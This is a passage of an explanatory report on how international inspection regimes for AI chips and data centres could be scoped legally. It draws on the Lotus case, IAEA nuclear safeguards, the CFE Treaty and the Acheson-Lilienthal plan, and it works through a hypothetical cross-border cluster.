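# Jurisdictional scope of international inspection regimes for AI compute

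## What an inspection mandate must define, and how computing power crosses borders

Under an international inspection regime for AI compute, states would let outside inspectors check the hardware that trains and runs artificial intelligence systems, and perhaps also what that hardware is doing. "Compute" covers both the computing power and the machines that supply it. The jurisdictional scope of such a regime is the set of chips, sites, companies and activities that its inspectors may examine, together with their authority to do so. Lawyers and policy researchers have tied scope to five things: the territory where a data centre stands, the chip itself, the rules of the state that supplied the chip, the activity the chip performs, and the company that runs the data centre. The choice matters because these five often point to different countries.

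### The hardware, and why anyone would inspect it

An AI chip is a processor that carries out very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work in training or running an AI model. The H100, which the US company Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures, is the usual unit of comparison. It performs up to roughly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. A data centre is a building that supplies such chips, often many thousands, with electricity, cooling and network connections.

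A training run is the long computation that produces a model from data. Regulators measure it by its total number of operations. The European Union's AI Act attaches stricter duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). A thousand H100s running at their theoretical peak would need about 116 days to reach that total, and longer in practice, since no run keeps every chip at its peak. Once training ends, the same chips can answer users' requests, so an inspector cannot tell from the number of chips in a building whether anyone is training a model there.

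The argument for inspecting hardware starts with the difficulty of inspecting anything else. Even developers cannot reliably verify the inner workings of their models, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations but do not speak for it. Compute seems more tractable to them. The most advanced models need a great deal of it, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are bulky and hard to hide. Sellers can withhold chips and inspectors can count them, while people can easily copy data and algorithms. Production is also concentrated, with TSMC alone manufacturing about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

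These advantages mostly help inspectors count chips and locate them. It is harder to determine what the chips are computing. The Board describes power meters and network monitors that engineers could fit to existing machines, but these measure energy and traffic and reveal nothing about the content of a computation. The Board also reports expert estimates of what it would take to develop hardware that could verify more than this between rival states. These estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

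### Four ways across a border

Export is the simplest way computing power crosses borders. A manufacturer or dealer ships chips, usually already mounted in servers, to a data centre in another country, and customs papers record the shipment. This trade has shifted with regulation. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by lawyers in The National Law Review, recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on sales to China in the early 2020s.

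Chips can then move again, because a server fits on a lorry and its first buyer may resell it, so an inventory that was right in January may be wrong by June. Malaysia lets companies import AI chips without a permit but since July 2025 has required one to export, re-export, tranship or transit high-performance US chips, according to a trade ministry statement reported in Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Malaysian customs officers still intercepted at least five illicit shipments of high-end chips in 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed*. That count is only a minimum for illicit shipments, since it excludes any that customs missed.

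In the third case, known as remote access, the hardware stays where it is. A customer in another country rents time on it, sends in a program and data over a network, and receives the results. For years this fell largely outside export control. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those controls, had advised that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). It therefore appeared that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips could rent them in nearby countries, until a US rule of November 2026 set out to prevent this. Because nothing passes through customs when a company rents computing power, the evidence is in contracts, customer files and network logs, most of which the data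 centre operator holds.

Finally, a developer can spread one training run over sites in several countries. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the sites periodically exchange and combine the corrections they have computed to keep the copies identical. Only these corrections cross the border, and no single site contains the whole run. The US rule already adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This wording is good evidence that regulators expect developers to spread training runs this way, but weak evidence that leading developers already do so across national borders.

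### The *Lotus* judgment: making a rule and entering a building

International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, a state's authority to make rules for persons, things or conduct, from jurisdiction to enforce, its authority to compel compliance through means such as arrest, seizure or entry. Many also treat the authority of courts to decide cases as a separate category. The usual starting point is the 1927 Lotus case, which arose from a collision at sea.

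On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkish police arrested its officer of the watch, a French citizen named Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested that Turkey needed a rule of international law entitling it to try a foreigner for what he had done aboard a French ship, and Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it.

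The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927), the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, decided for Turkey. It held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. Within its own territory, however, a state has wide discretion to apply its laws and courts to people, property and acts abroad. Turkey had stayed within both limits, because its police made the arrest in a Turkish port and the deaths had occurred on a Turkish vessel, which the Court treated as Turkish soil.

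The holding on discretion has held up less well than the prohibition on acting abroad. The judges split six to six and the President's casting vote settled the case, as one of the dissenters recorded (Moore, in *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore*). Eighty years later, Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, considered it still unclear whether a state needs a recognised basis for its rules or merely the absence of a prohibition; either way, it must show a sufficient connection with whatever it wants to regulate. A survey by the secretariat of the International Law Commission, which the United Nations published in 2006, restates the prohibition in terms that apply directly to an inspector, saying that the organs of one state may not be physically present or perform their functions in another without that state's consent. Among the breaches it mentions is Israel's abduction of the Nazi official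 Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960. By contrast, a Scottish court could sit in the Netherlands to try the Lockerbie bombing case because the states concerned had agreed to it.

Four legal grounds for making rules matter most for compute, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary of the law by US jurists, lists all four. A state may regulate conduct, persons and things within its territory, and its nationals wherever they are. It may also regulate conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, substantial effects within its territory, and certain acts by foreigners abroad against its security.

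The state that hosts a data centre has the simplest claim to jurisdiction, based on territory. A state can also claim jurisdiction over an operator or developer that is its national, although lawyers can argue over whose national a company is. Oxman lists the state of incorporation, the state where the company has its seat and, for some purposes, the state of those who control it. The last link can be too weak. In the *Barcelona Traction* case, the International Court of Justice refused to hear Belgium's claim on behalf of a company incorporated in Canada, although most of the shareholders were Belgian. Jurisdiction based on effects can be stretched the furthest. Few people dispute it when the effect is a death on a ship, but economic activity in one country has effects in many, and so would an AI model that anyone can reach online. Oxman's examples of jurisdiction to protect the state are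 fairly narrow (counterfeit currency, false statements to officials, attacks on diplomats), while the United Nations survey also includes foreign threats to national security. A government that sees advanced AI as a military matter would rely on the wider version.

None of these grounds lets a state enforce its rules inside another country. Suppose a state relies on the nationality ground to forbid its companies to host training runs above a certain size anywhere in the world. If one of those companies runs a data centre abroad, the state can order its head office to hand over records, fine it, seize its assets at home, or prosecute a manager who comes within reach, much as Turkey waited for the *Lotus* to dock. A company with most of its business in that state may well give way. But the state's officials may not enter the foreign building and examine the racks unless the host state agrees.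 Even milder measures have led other governments to protest, as Oxman notes of court orders compelling foreigners to produce evidence. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about data centres. The host state, the operator's home state and the users' state may all claim jurisdiction over one facility, and whether any of them gains control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

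### What a mandate has to fix

An inspection mandate is the legal instrument that defines what inspectors may examine, where, and with whose consent. Its drafters must decide five things.

An inspection mandate must first define what is to be inspected. This could be individual chips by serial number, the total performance of a cluster, the records of who rented it, or the computation under way. Nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspection carried out by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), can cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities or only listed items, and a compute treaty would face a similar choice. The mandate must also define where inspectors may go, either only to sites that a government has declared or to any building on its territory where they have reason to look. Limiting inspections to declared sites is easier to negotiate, but it encourages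 evaders to use undeclared buildings.

A mandate must define whom it binds, which is difficult because one room may involve a landlord, an owner of the chips, an operator and a customer. The Malaysian firm Speedmatrix, for instance, rents space in other companies' data centres and brings in its own servers. A duty that falls only on the landlord would produce good information about electricity and floor space but perhaps very little about who is using the machines. The mandate must also define what triggers an inspection, which might be a fixed calendar, a quantity of chips, a change of customer or a suspicion raised by another party. A fixed calendar is a poor trigger when computing power is rented, because a new customer can take over a cluster between two visits without any change to the hardware.

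Finally, a mandate must define who consents to inspections, and whether they consent once, in a treaty, or separately for each visit. Under *Lotus*, foreign officials need the host state's consent. The operator's cooperation makes a visit easier but cannot replace that consent. A host that must approve every visit can also delay one, so inspectors have good reason to want consent in advance. Host states and developers, by contrast, worry about what inspections could disclose. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts, such as a cluster's location or capacity, may reveal strategically sensitive information.

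No treaty in force appears to give international inspectors a right to enter a data centre and examine AI compute. The Board discusses international verification as something states could develop, and in 2024 Bernabei and colleagues described an "IAEA for AI" as a proposal from industry, academics and the UN Secretary-General. Neither work surveys the treaties in force in December 2026, so the conclusion is probable, and a bilateral arrangement could have escaped notice. The US rule of November 2026 reaches data centres worldwide, but it is national law and cannot supply a host state's consent to entry.

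### A hypothetical case

A company incorporated in Singapore operates 1,000 H100 chips. Nvidia designed them in the United States and TSMC made them in Taiwan. Five hundred are in a data centre in Malaysia and five hundred are in a data centre in Indonesia. The company has linked the two sites so that they work as one system, and rents the whole system to an AI developer headquartered in China. At first, every chip is at the location listed in the company's records.

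| Claimant | Connection with the case | Ground for making a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 500 chips are on its territory | Territory |
| Indonesia | 500 chips are on its territory | Territory |
| Singapore | The operator is a Singapore company | Nationality |
| China | The developer has its headquarters there | Nationality |
| United States | A US company designed the chips | Effects or protection of the state; US export law also claims authority over the chip itself |
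| Taiwan | A Taiwanese company made the chips there | Territory at the time of manufacture and export |

The US rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 750 H100s, according to a conversion by the news site TechCrunch that appears in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By the same conversion, each site has about 8 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but the linked system exceeds it with about 16 million. Malaysian and Indonesian inspectors would each see only half of the system. The Singapore company knows about the whole system, but its head office contains none of the chips. The developer in China knows what the run is for, but it may regard that as a trade secret, or its government may regard it as a state secret.

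This invented case closely resembles a real one. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has subsidiaries in countries including Malaysia and Indonesia, and the Financial Times has named the Chinese group Alibaba as a major customer of its South-East Asian cloud business, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed passed restricted chips to Chinese customers, and in November 2026 they barred it from buying more. The company has denied wrongdoing. Internal records reviewed by Reuters do not identify who used the computing power or show hardware reaching China, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia AI chip contracts*.

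Each government involved has started from its own law. Washington relies on its export controls. Singapore is investigating suspected breaches of its domestic law, but says it does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries" (Khaleej Times, *What is Megaspeed?*, 2026). Malaysia's trade ministry is asking whether anyone re-exported chips without the permit that Malaysian law requires. A government could complete any of these inquiries without establishing what the rented chips had computed.

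## The case for inspecting by territory and state jurisdiction

Under the territorial approach, each state that joins a compute treaty would open every relevant data centre it governs to inspectors, regardless of who owns the chips, runs the site or rents time on it. Comprehensive nuclear safeguards work in roughly this way, so inspectors could draw on half a century of practice, including some well-documented failures.

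The case for inspecting by territory and jurisdiction starts from consent, because a state can admit inspectors only to places over which it has authority. According to the IAEA's *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989), a study by the agency's secretariat, the IAEA cannot carry out safeguards within a state's jurisdiction without that state's consent, and membership of the agency does not count as consent. The state has to conclude a separate safeguards agreement. Its government is then also best placed to make the agreement work, because its officials can order an operator to unlock a room or produce its customer files.

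Assigning responsibility by territory should also make coverage complete. Almost every building on land stands in exactly one state, whereas the companies involved in it may have several nationalities. If each member is responsible for every site on its territory, no site will be missed because two members each thought the other was responsible. Inspectors would also have a single government to question when something goes wrong. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a host government could reasonably be expected to detect a violation on its territory before an international verifier did. If the government had a duty to report violations, failing to report one could be a sign of complicity.

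All this holds only among members. A data centre in a state that has not joined lies outside the scheme, however large it is.

### The wording of a comprehensive agreement

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. Each state signs its own agreement, usually with only small changes from a model, INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972). The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), for example, repeats the model's clauses on scope and transfers almost word for word.

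Under the model agreement, INFCIRC/153, a state accepts safeguards on all "source or special fissionable material" (broadly uranium, thorium and plutonium) in every peaceful nuclear activity "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". The agreement does not define territory, jurisdiction or control, so what each term adds is partly a matter of interpretation.

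Most nuclear material is covered because it is on the state's territory. Ownership makes no difference, so uranium in a reactor there counts even if it belongs to a foreign company. A compute treaty with the same wording would make Malaysia responsible for declaring a US company's data centre near Kuala Lumpur.

Covering jurisdiction as well as territory seems to add places where a state has legal authority without owning the ground, such as a military base abroad. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, treats US bases abroad as part of the United States when applying US law, while recognising that they are also part of the host's territory. The two governments therefore have to specify who is responsible for what. The NRC was writing about domestic licences, not safeguards, but a data centre on such a base would create the same overlap.

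"Under the jurisdiction" of a state could also be read much more broadly. As the previous section explained, a state may make rules for its nationals wherever they are, so one could argue that every cluster a Singapore company runs abroad is under Singapore's jurisdiction. Two governments would then have to declare the same site. Inspectors could compare the two declarations, which might reveal omissions, but double declaration would weaken the claim that each site has one accountable government. For nuclear material, the transfer rules described below count against the broad reading because they make one state at a time responsible for material that crosses a border.

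Control "anywhere" covers activities that the state runs in places where it may have no legal authority, such as a government laboratory's project in a friendly country. Without this phrase, a state could escape safeguards by moving its programme abroad. The phrase could matter more for compute than it has for uranium, because remote access lets a customer control a machine without being near it. A defence ministry that rented 10,000 chips abroad and trained its own model on them would arguably control that activity. A private developer that did the same would not fit the wording unless someone could prove that its government was directing the work, so drafters who wanted to include private tenants would have to do so explicitly.

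Because safeguards apply only to "peaceful" activities, a state may withdraw material from them for a military use other than explosives, such as ship propulsion. It must inform the IAEA, keep it informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and accept safeguards again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. But the agency has no right to approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. If a compute treaty copied this clause, a state could report how many chips its armed forces held and refuse to let inspectors see them. Some governments may sign only on those terms, but the exception would leave out some of the training runs that other governments worry about most.

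Within the agreed scope, the state keeps the accounts and the IAEA checks them. Routine inspectors may examine the records and visit only "strategic points" agreed in advance, where they can best measure or watch the material. The smallest facilities receive at most one routine inspection a year. Inspectors usually give between 24 hours' and a week's notice, but may make some routine visits unannounced. The state may turn down individual inspectors and send its own officials to accompany the rest, and the agency must protect industrial secrets. These limits address several of host states' and developers' worries about disclosure. They also give a government that has already consented by treaty many smaller opportunities to delay inspections.

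### What happens when material crosses a border

A territorial scheme needs a rule for things that move, and INFCIRC/153 has a fairly complete one. It uses a unit called the effective kilogram, which weights nuclear material by its usefulness. For plutonium, this is the weight in kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Thirty kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% amount to 30 × 0.2² = 1.2 effective kilograms, while the same weight enriched to 5% amounts to 0.075. TPP, the US export-control measure for chips, similarly counts performance instead of the number of devices.

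Suppose a member state exports the 1.2 effective kilograms to another member. Because the shipment exceeds one effective kilogram, the exporter must notify the IAEA after the parties conclude their contract, and normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. The notice identifies the material, the destination, the dates, and the point at which the importer will become responsible for the material. Small shipments to the same state within three months count together, so splitting the consignment that way does not avoid the duty, although small shipments to different states count separately.

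IAEA inspectors may then identify and measure the material before it leaves, and may put seals on it. They may not delay the shipment.

The exporter is responsible for the material until the importer assumes responsibility. The two states choose the point of handover, which can be no later than when the material reaches its destination. A country along the route does not become responsible merely because the material passes through its territory or travels on a ship under its flag. The importer must send the agency its own notice by the day it assumes responsibility, so the agency can compare two accounts of the shipment. Inspectors may also examine the shipment when it is unpacked. If either state believes that material has gone missing on the way, it must file a special report.

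Safeguards under the exporter's agreement end once the importer has taken responsibility for the material, and the IAEA records the transfer and the new application of safeguards. When both states are members, one of them is always responsible. But an exporter may send material to a state where the IAEA will not safeguard it. The exporter then only has to arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer within three months of accepting responsibility, and after that confirmation the material is outside the scheme. Item-specific safeguards, which follow listed items and what they produce, handle this problem differently.

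Much of this would suit chips. Inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers, without the measurement errors that complicate work with powders and liquids. It is more doubtful that the transit rule would suit them. The rule works for uranium because an exporter usually knows where its consignment is, whereas resellers can leave a crate of servers in a free port for weeks and change the buyer. Malaysia's permit requirement already covers transhipment and transit, so at least one government wants more control over goods in transit than the nuclear rule gives. Malaysia has no such permit for imports, so it would need new rules before it could send an inspectorate the kind of import notice that INFCIRC/153 requires.

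The transfer rules do not cover remote access, because a change of tenant involves no shipment. The host state still has jurisdiction over the operator and could require it to report new customers above a certain size, but the treaty would have to create this new duty.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

A declaration can be accurate but omit important activities. In August 1989 the IAEA study listed the nuclear facilities in Iraq known from information supplied to the agency: two research reactors, an experimental fuel fabrication plant and a separate storage facility. Iraq had had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force since 1972, but in 1991 the agency uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that Iraq had not declared.

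The problem was how inspections were done, not the scope of the agreement. The agreement covered "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities, and the states that negotiated INFCIRC/153 had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material that a state reported. But for twenty years inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites, one facility at a time. They looked for undeclared production at those sites but not elsewhere in the country. After 1991 the agency's governing bodies confirmed its right and duty to check whether declarations were complete.

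The agreement already allowed inspectors to look elsewhere through a special inspection. The IAEA may request access beyond the agreed points if what a state has provided is not enough for the agency to do its job. But the two must first consult, and the state must agree to the access. If they disagree, the question can go to arbitration, or the agency's Board of Governors can call on the state to act at once. The Board did this in February 1993, when it decided that access to two additional sites in North Korea was "essential and urgent". North Korea did not grant access, even though inspectors had a legal basis for the visit, and in April the Board reported the country to the UN Security Council. Access also depended on the government's willingness in South Africa, where the process went much better. South Africa had given up its nuclear weapons voluntarily, and the agency verified the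 dismantlement and took on the job of checking whether the country's first declarations were complete.

The Additional Protocol was the longer-term response. The IAEA's Board approved the model text in May 1997, and a state that accepts it gives inspectors wider access than its safeguards agreement does. According to a 2002 IAEA booklet, routine access had generally been limited to strategic points in declared facilities. Under the protocol, a state must provide access to any place on a nuclear site, to other locations where nuclear material is or may be present, and to any location where fuel-cycle work is or could be under way. If it cannot provide access to a location in this last category, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.

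According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, states must also disclose more, including information on fuel-cycle research, every stage from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and the manufacture and export of nuclear-related equipment. Inspectors gain short-notice access and may collect environmental samples. A compute treaty could ask for similar information about server assembly, cooling equipment and large new power connections, all of which a hidden data centre would need. Environmental sampling has no good equivalent, because a data centre's heat and power demand disappear when its machines are switched off, whereas traces of uranium can survive a clean-up.

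Participation in nuclear safeguards has grown, though slowly. In September 2002, according to the IAEA, 49 of the 182 non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had no safeguards agreement in force under the treaty, and only 27 states were applying an Additional Protocol. By May 2023, four states lacked a comprehensive agreement and 135 had ratified a protocol, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). This is strong evidence that nearly every state will accept inspection of its own territory if the others do. The pace is less encouraging, because the 2023 figures come more than fifty years after the NPT entered into force, and an AI chip may be obsolete within a few years.

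Most of those states have little to inspect. In 2002 the IAEA counted more than 120 with little or no nuclear material. Such states can suspend many of the detailed rules, although they must still report imports and exports, and inspectors generally do not visit them. A compute inspectorate would be tempted to save effort in the same way, since most countries have few advanced AI chips. This would be riskier for compute, because a country with almost none could have a large cluster within months if somebody shipped the servers and the electricity was available.

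### Proposals for compute

Baker and colleagues adapted an IAEA framework to AI. Organisations that own or use large amounts of compute would declare what they own and what they use it for. In an international agreement, a government could be the party trying to prove its compliance, and it would bind the companies within its territory. The other parties, or a body acting for them, would then check that the declared uses are genuine and permitted, and that nothing large is missing from the declarations. An operator could run an undeclared job on a declared cluster, or hide a whole cluster, as Iraq hid its nuclear programme.

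A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so a regime that verified declared data centres perfectly would still be a bad one if it searched poorly for hidden ones. The paper's main tools for finding hidden clusters are checks on samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. It treats inspections of suspicious buildings as a supplement, because a state could build underground or under water and developers can increasingly spread training over many smaller sites. A territorial mandate would therefore depend heavily on information from sources other than site visits.

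AI compute does not always fit neatly within one state's territory. Baker and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if a single entity controls them, even when they are in many places. Such a cluster can span several states, but a state's declaration can cover only the part within its borders. They also note that every state hosting large-scale compute would need to take part, because a state outside the regime could misuse its chips or rent them to a member. They suggest that states could use export controls and energy policy to keep the hardware in cooperative countries, an approach that relies partly on the supplier's power to decide who gets chips. Their RAND working paper had not gone through formal peer review, and they think many of its technical methods could probably be circumvented until research improves them. The paper's division of the problem is more reliable than any forecast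 of how well a particular method would perform.

An earlier proposal, by Robert Trager and co-authors in 2023, is a light form of the territorial approach in which an international body would certify states rather than firms. The body would have far fewer subjects to examine, and each government would deal with its own companies. But a certificate would be evidence mainly about a country's rules and regulators, and a well-regulated country can still contain a cluster that its regulators have missed.

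The newest proposal, from Uppsala University, is *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). It uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 to examine who does the inspecting. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. For example, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, compared with 4.9% for bilateral ones. Institutional inspectors also relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties inspecting each other did.

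The proposal therefore calls for a new organisation with three layers. The main layer would continuously monitor power-grid data, semiconductor exports, patterns of cloud use and voluntary company reports. In the second, inspectors would visit the largest facilities routinely, and any site when the data looked odd or a member asked. In the third, certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to accuse another. The proposal includes this trigger because states have historically been unwilling to demand challenge inspections of a country with a powerful patron.

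The figures support an international inspectorate less firmly than the proposal suggests. Although the difference is tenfold, fewer than half of the multilateral cases (47.4%) used institutional inspectors. The database also cannot show whether the choice of inspector made a treaty work better, and the analysis came out of a two-day research event, which is a reason to treat it as preliminary. On scope, the proposal's main limitation is that it has no rule about territory. Members would presumably open sites on their own soil, as in the treaties it draws on, but much of the monitoring data would come from exporters and cloud companies. If a customer in one country caused a grid anomaly in another, the proposal does not settle who would have to explain it.

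### The treaty that ended at the Urals

In the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed in November 1990 to limit their heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armoured combat vehicles in that area, along with set numbers of aircraft and helicopters (Los Angeles Times, 1990). Its members had to destroy any weapons above those limits.

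Before signing the CFE Treaty, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, artillery pieces and armoured vehicles to storage sites on its own territory east of the Urals. *The CFE Treaty*, a report by a US congressional committee, attributes this partly to cuts that Moscow had announced on its own, partly to its agreements with Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany, and partly to the Soviet defence establishment's wish to avoid destroying the equipment. Not all of the transfers were therefore evasion, and there is no obvious way to separate the motives.

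In any case, the moves had a large effect on the treaty. US officials had told the committee a year earlier that the Soviet Union would have to destroy some 100,000 items, and more than half of these had since left Europe. By October 1990, officials expected it to destroy about 50,000. The final Soviet obligation was almost 23,500. The moves did not violate the treaty because no state had signed it yet.

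Moscow's data at the time of signature showed that it had also transferred 6,289 items inside the zone to the naval infantry, coastal defence, civil defence and Strategic Rocket Forces, which it regarded as outside the limits. Other governments considered this a serious breach, and many, including the United States, suspended ratification.

The Soviet Union made two declarations on 14 June 1991 to resolve the dispute. In the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), it promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. In the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), it capped the equipment of the disputed units, under obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty". The promise about weapons beyond the Urals was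 a political commitment and covered 14,500 items, well under a third of what the Soviet Union had moved east.

Russia inherited the pledge but missed the deadline. By then it had destroyed 1,141 tanks, 608 armoured vehicles and 2,709 artillery pieces, about 31% of the total, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The foundation also reported that a defence ministry official blamed a lack of money and asked for three more years. Moscow later agreed to honour the pledge, which the foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* describes as "not part of the CFE Treaty".

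Compute negotiators could avoid an exact repeat by covering the whole territory of every member, as INFCIRC/153 does, so that no member had an exempt region like Siberia to move chips into. But companies could still send chips to non-members during the talks, and talks on AI might well last longer than the two years these took. An initial inventory modelled on nuclear safeguards would record what a state had when its agreement entered into force, so it would miss chips exported earlier. Drafters could also ask for a declaration of recent exports, or choose a baseline date earlier than signature. If the treaty exempted military sites, a government could reassign a civilian cluster to its armed forces, which would parallel the dispute over coastal and naval units.

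### The Singapore company's two sites

In the hypothetical case, a Singapore company runs 500 H100s in Malaysia and 500 in Indonesia as one system and rents it to a Chinese developer. Suppose that all four states have joined a treaty modelled on INFCIRC/153 that covers every AI chip. Malaysia and Indonesia would each declare 500 chips, and an international agency would hold both declarations. The confidentiality rule would stop the agency from telling Malaysia what Indonesia had reported, but its staff could notice that the same operator appeared in both declarations and ask whether the sites were connected. This is an advantage of an international inspectorate over separate national ones. INFCIRC/153 already lets the IAEA consider how far a state's nuclear activities are interrelated with those of other states when it decides how intensively to inspect.

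Now suppose that the treaty covers only sites above the US threshold, about 750 H100s. Neither host would have to declare anything. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for individual checks at half the level that matters, which here would be about 375 chips, and both sites would then be covered. The company could respond by adding a third country and putting about 333 chips in each. A lower threshold helps, but only a rule that adds up linked sites across borders would solve the problem, and such a rule depends on knowing who controls them. (Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months, so a system of this size would probably fall below their own threshold anyway.)

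Singapore's duties would depend on how broadly the parties read "jurisdiction". On the narrow reading, Singapore would have nothing to declare because no chips are in its territory, even though the company's head office is there. China would have a duty only if its government controlled the developer's work. The host states could require the company to name its tenant, which would probably be the most useful thing a territorial treaty added. Inspectors would need technical methods or the tenant's cooperation to find out what the tenant was computing.

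The company then decides to move its Malaysian servers to a country that has not joined. Malaysia notifies the agency, inspectors check the serial numbers and seal the crates, and the new host confirms their arrival. Everyone has followed the rules, but 500 chips are now outside the scheme. Once the company reconnects them, the two halves can continue the same training run. Inspectors in Indonesia might notice traffic to the new site, but they would have no right to visit it.

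## The case for obligations that stay with the chip

The Singapore company could take 500 chips out of the territorial scheme without breaking a rule because the duty to admit inspectors belonged to Malaysia. A treaty could instead attach the duty to each chip. Whoever held a chip would have to report where it was, show it to inspectors on request, and pass it on only to someone who accepted the same terms. A resale or a move would change who owed the duty but would not end it.

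This design is attractive mainly because advanced chips are scarce and come from very few factories. A developer needs thousands of them to train a large model. An authority that recorded chips as they left the factories of TSMC and the few other advanced chipmakers would begin with a nearly complete list of new production. A government searching its own territory for data centres could not expect its records to be as complete.

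The design also requires less of governments. A state that would never open its whole AI sector to inspectors might let them see 2,000 imported chips if it could not get the chips otherwise. India, Israel and Pakistan have long accepted nuclear inspections on similar terms while keeping other nuclear facilities closed.

### The plan to own the world's uranium

In January 1946 a US State Department committee asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the consultants unanimously rejected a plan to ban atomic weapons, leave each country its own nuclear industry, and send in inspectors. Most steps towards a bomb are also steps towards a power station, so inspectors would have to work out the purpose of legal plants. By one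 estimate, a single uranium-enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and the consultants doubted that anyone with the necessary skills would want such a dreary job.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate all the plants that could make explosive material. The Authority would lease less dangerous material to governments for research and power reactors. It would still own that material, and the leases would give its staff access to the buildings where governments used it. Because nobody else could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would itself be a warning sign. According to the report, it would be far easier to discover an operation that should not exist than to detect the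 misuse of a lawful one.

A chip register would offer the same advantage. An inspector who found 3,000 unregistered chips in a warehouse would have evidence of a violation without knowing what the chips had computed.

But AI chips are harder to define than uranium. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and Barnard and colleagues conceded that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. A developer who cannot buy H100s can use more of an older processor and pay more for electricity, so the boundary around "AI chips" is mostly a matter of cost. Someone would have to redraw it as chips and algorithms improved. Barnard and colleagues anticipated a similar problem and wanted the Authority to do its own research, partly so that it would be the first to know if other materials became dangerous.

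The Soviet Union vetoed a version of the proposal, the Baruch Plan, at the United Nations, according to Wikipedia's article *Acheson–Lilienthal Report*. Part of Europe did adopt common ownership. Under the Euratom treaty, in force since 1958, the European Atomic Energy Community owns materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. But the treaty began with six neighbouring countries, so it is weak evidence that rival powers would agree to common ownership of chips. Companies would also resist giving up ownership of chips they had already bought.

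### How safeguards spread from one item to the next

The IAEA's item-specific safeguards do not affect ownership. Their rules, set out in *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968), usually called INFCIRC/66, apply to listed material, equipment and facilities. An item can be listed in three ways: the agency supplies it or arranges its supply, the parties to a supply deal ask the agency to safeguard it, or a state volunteers it.

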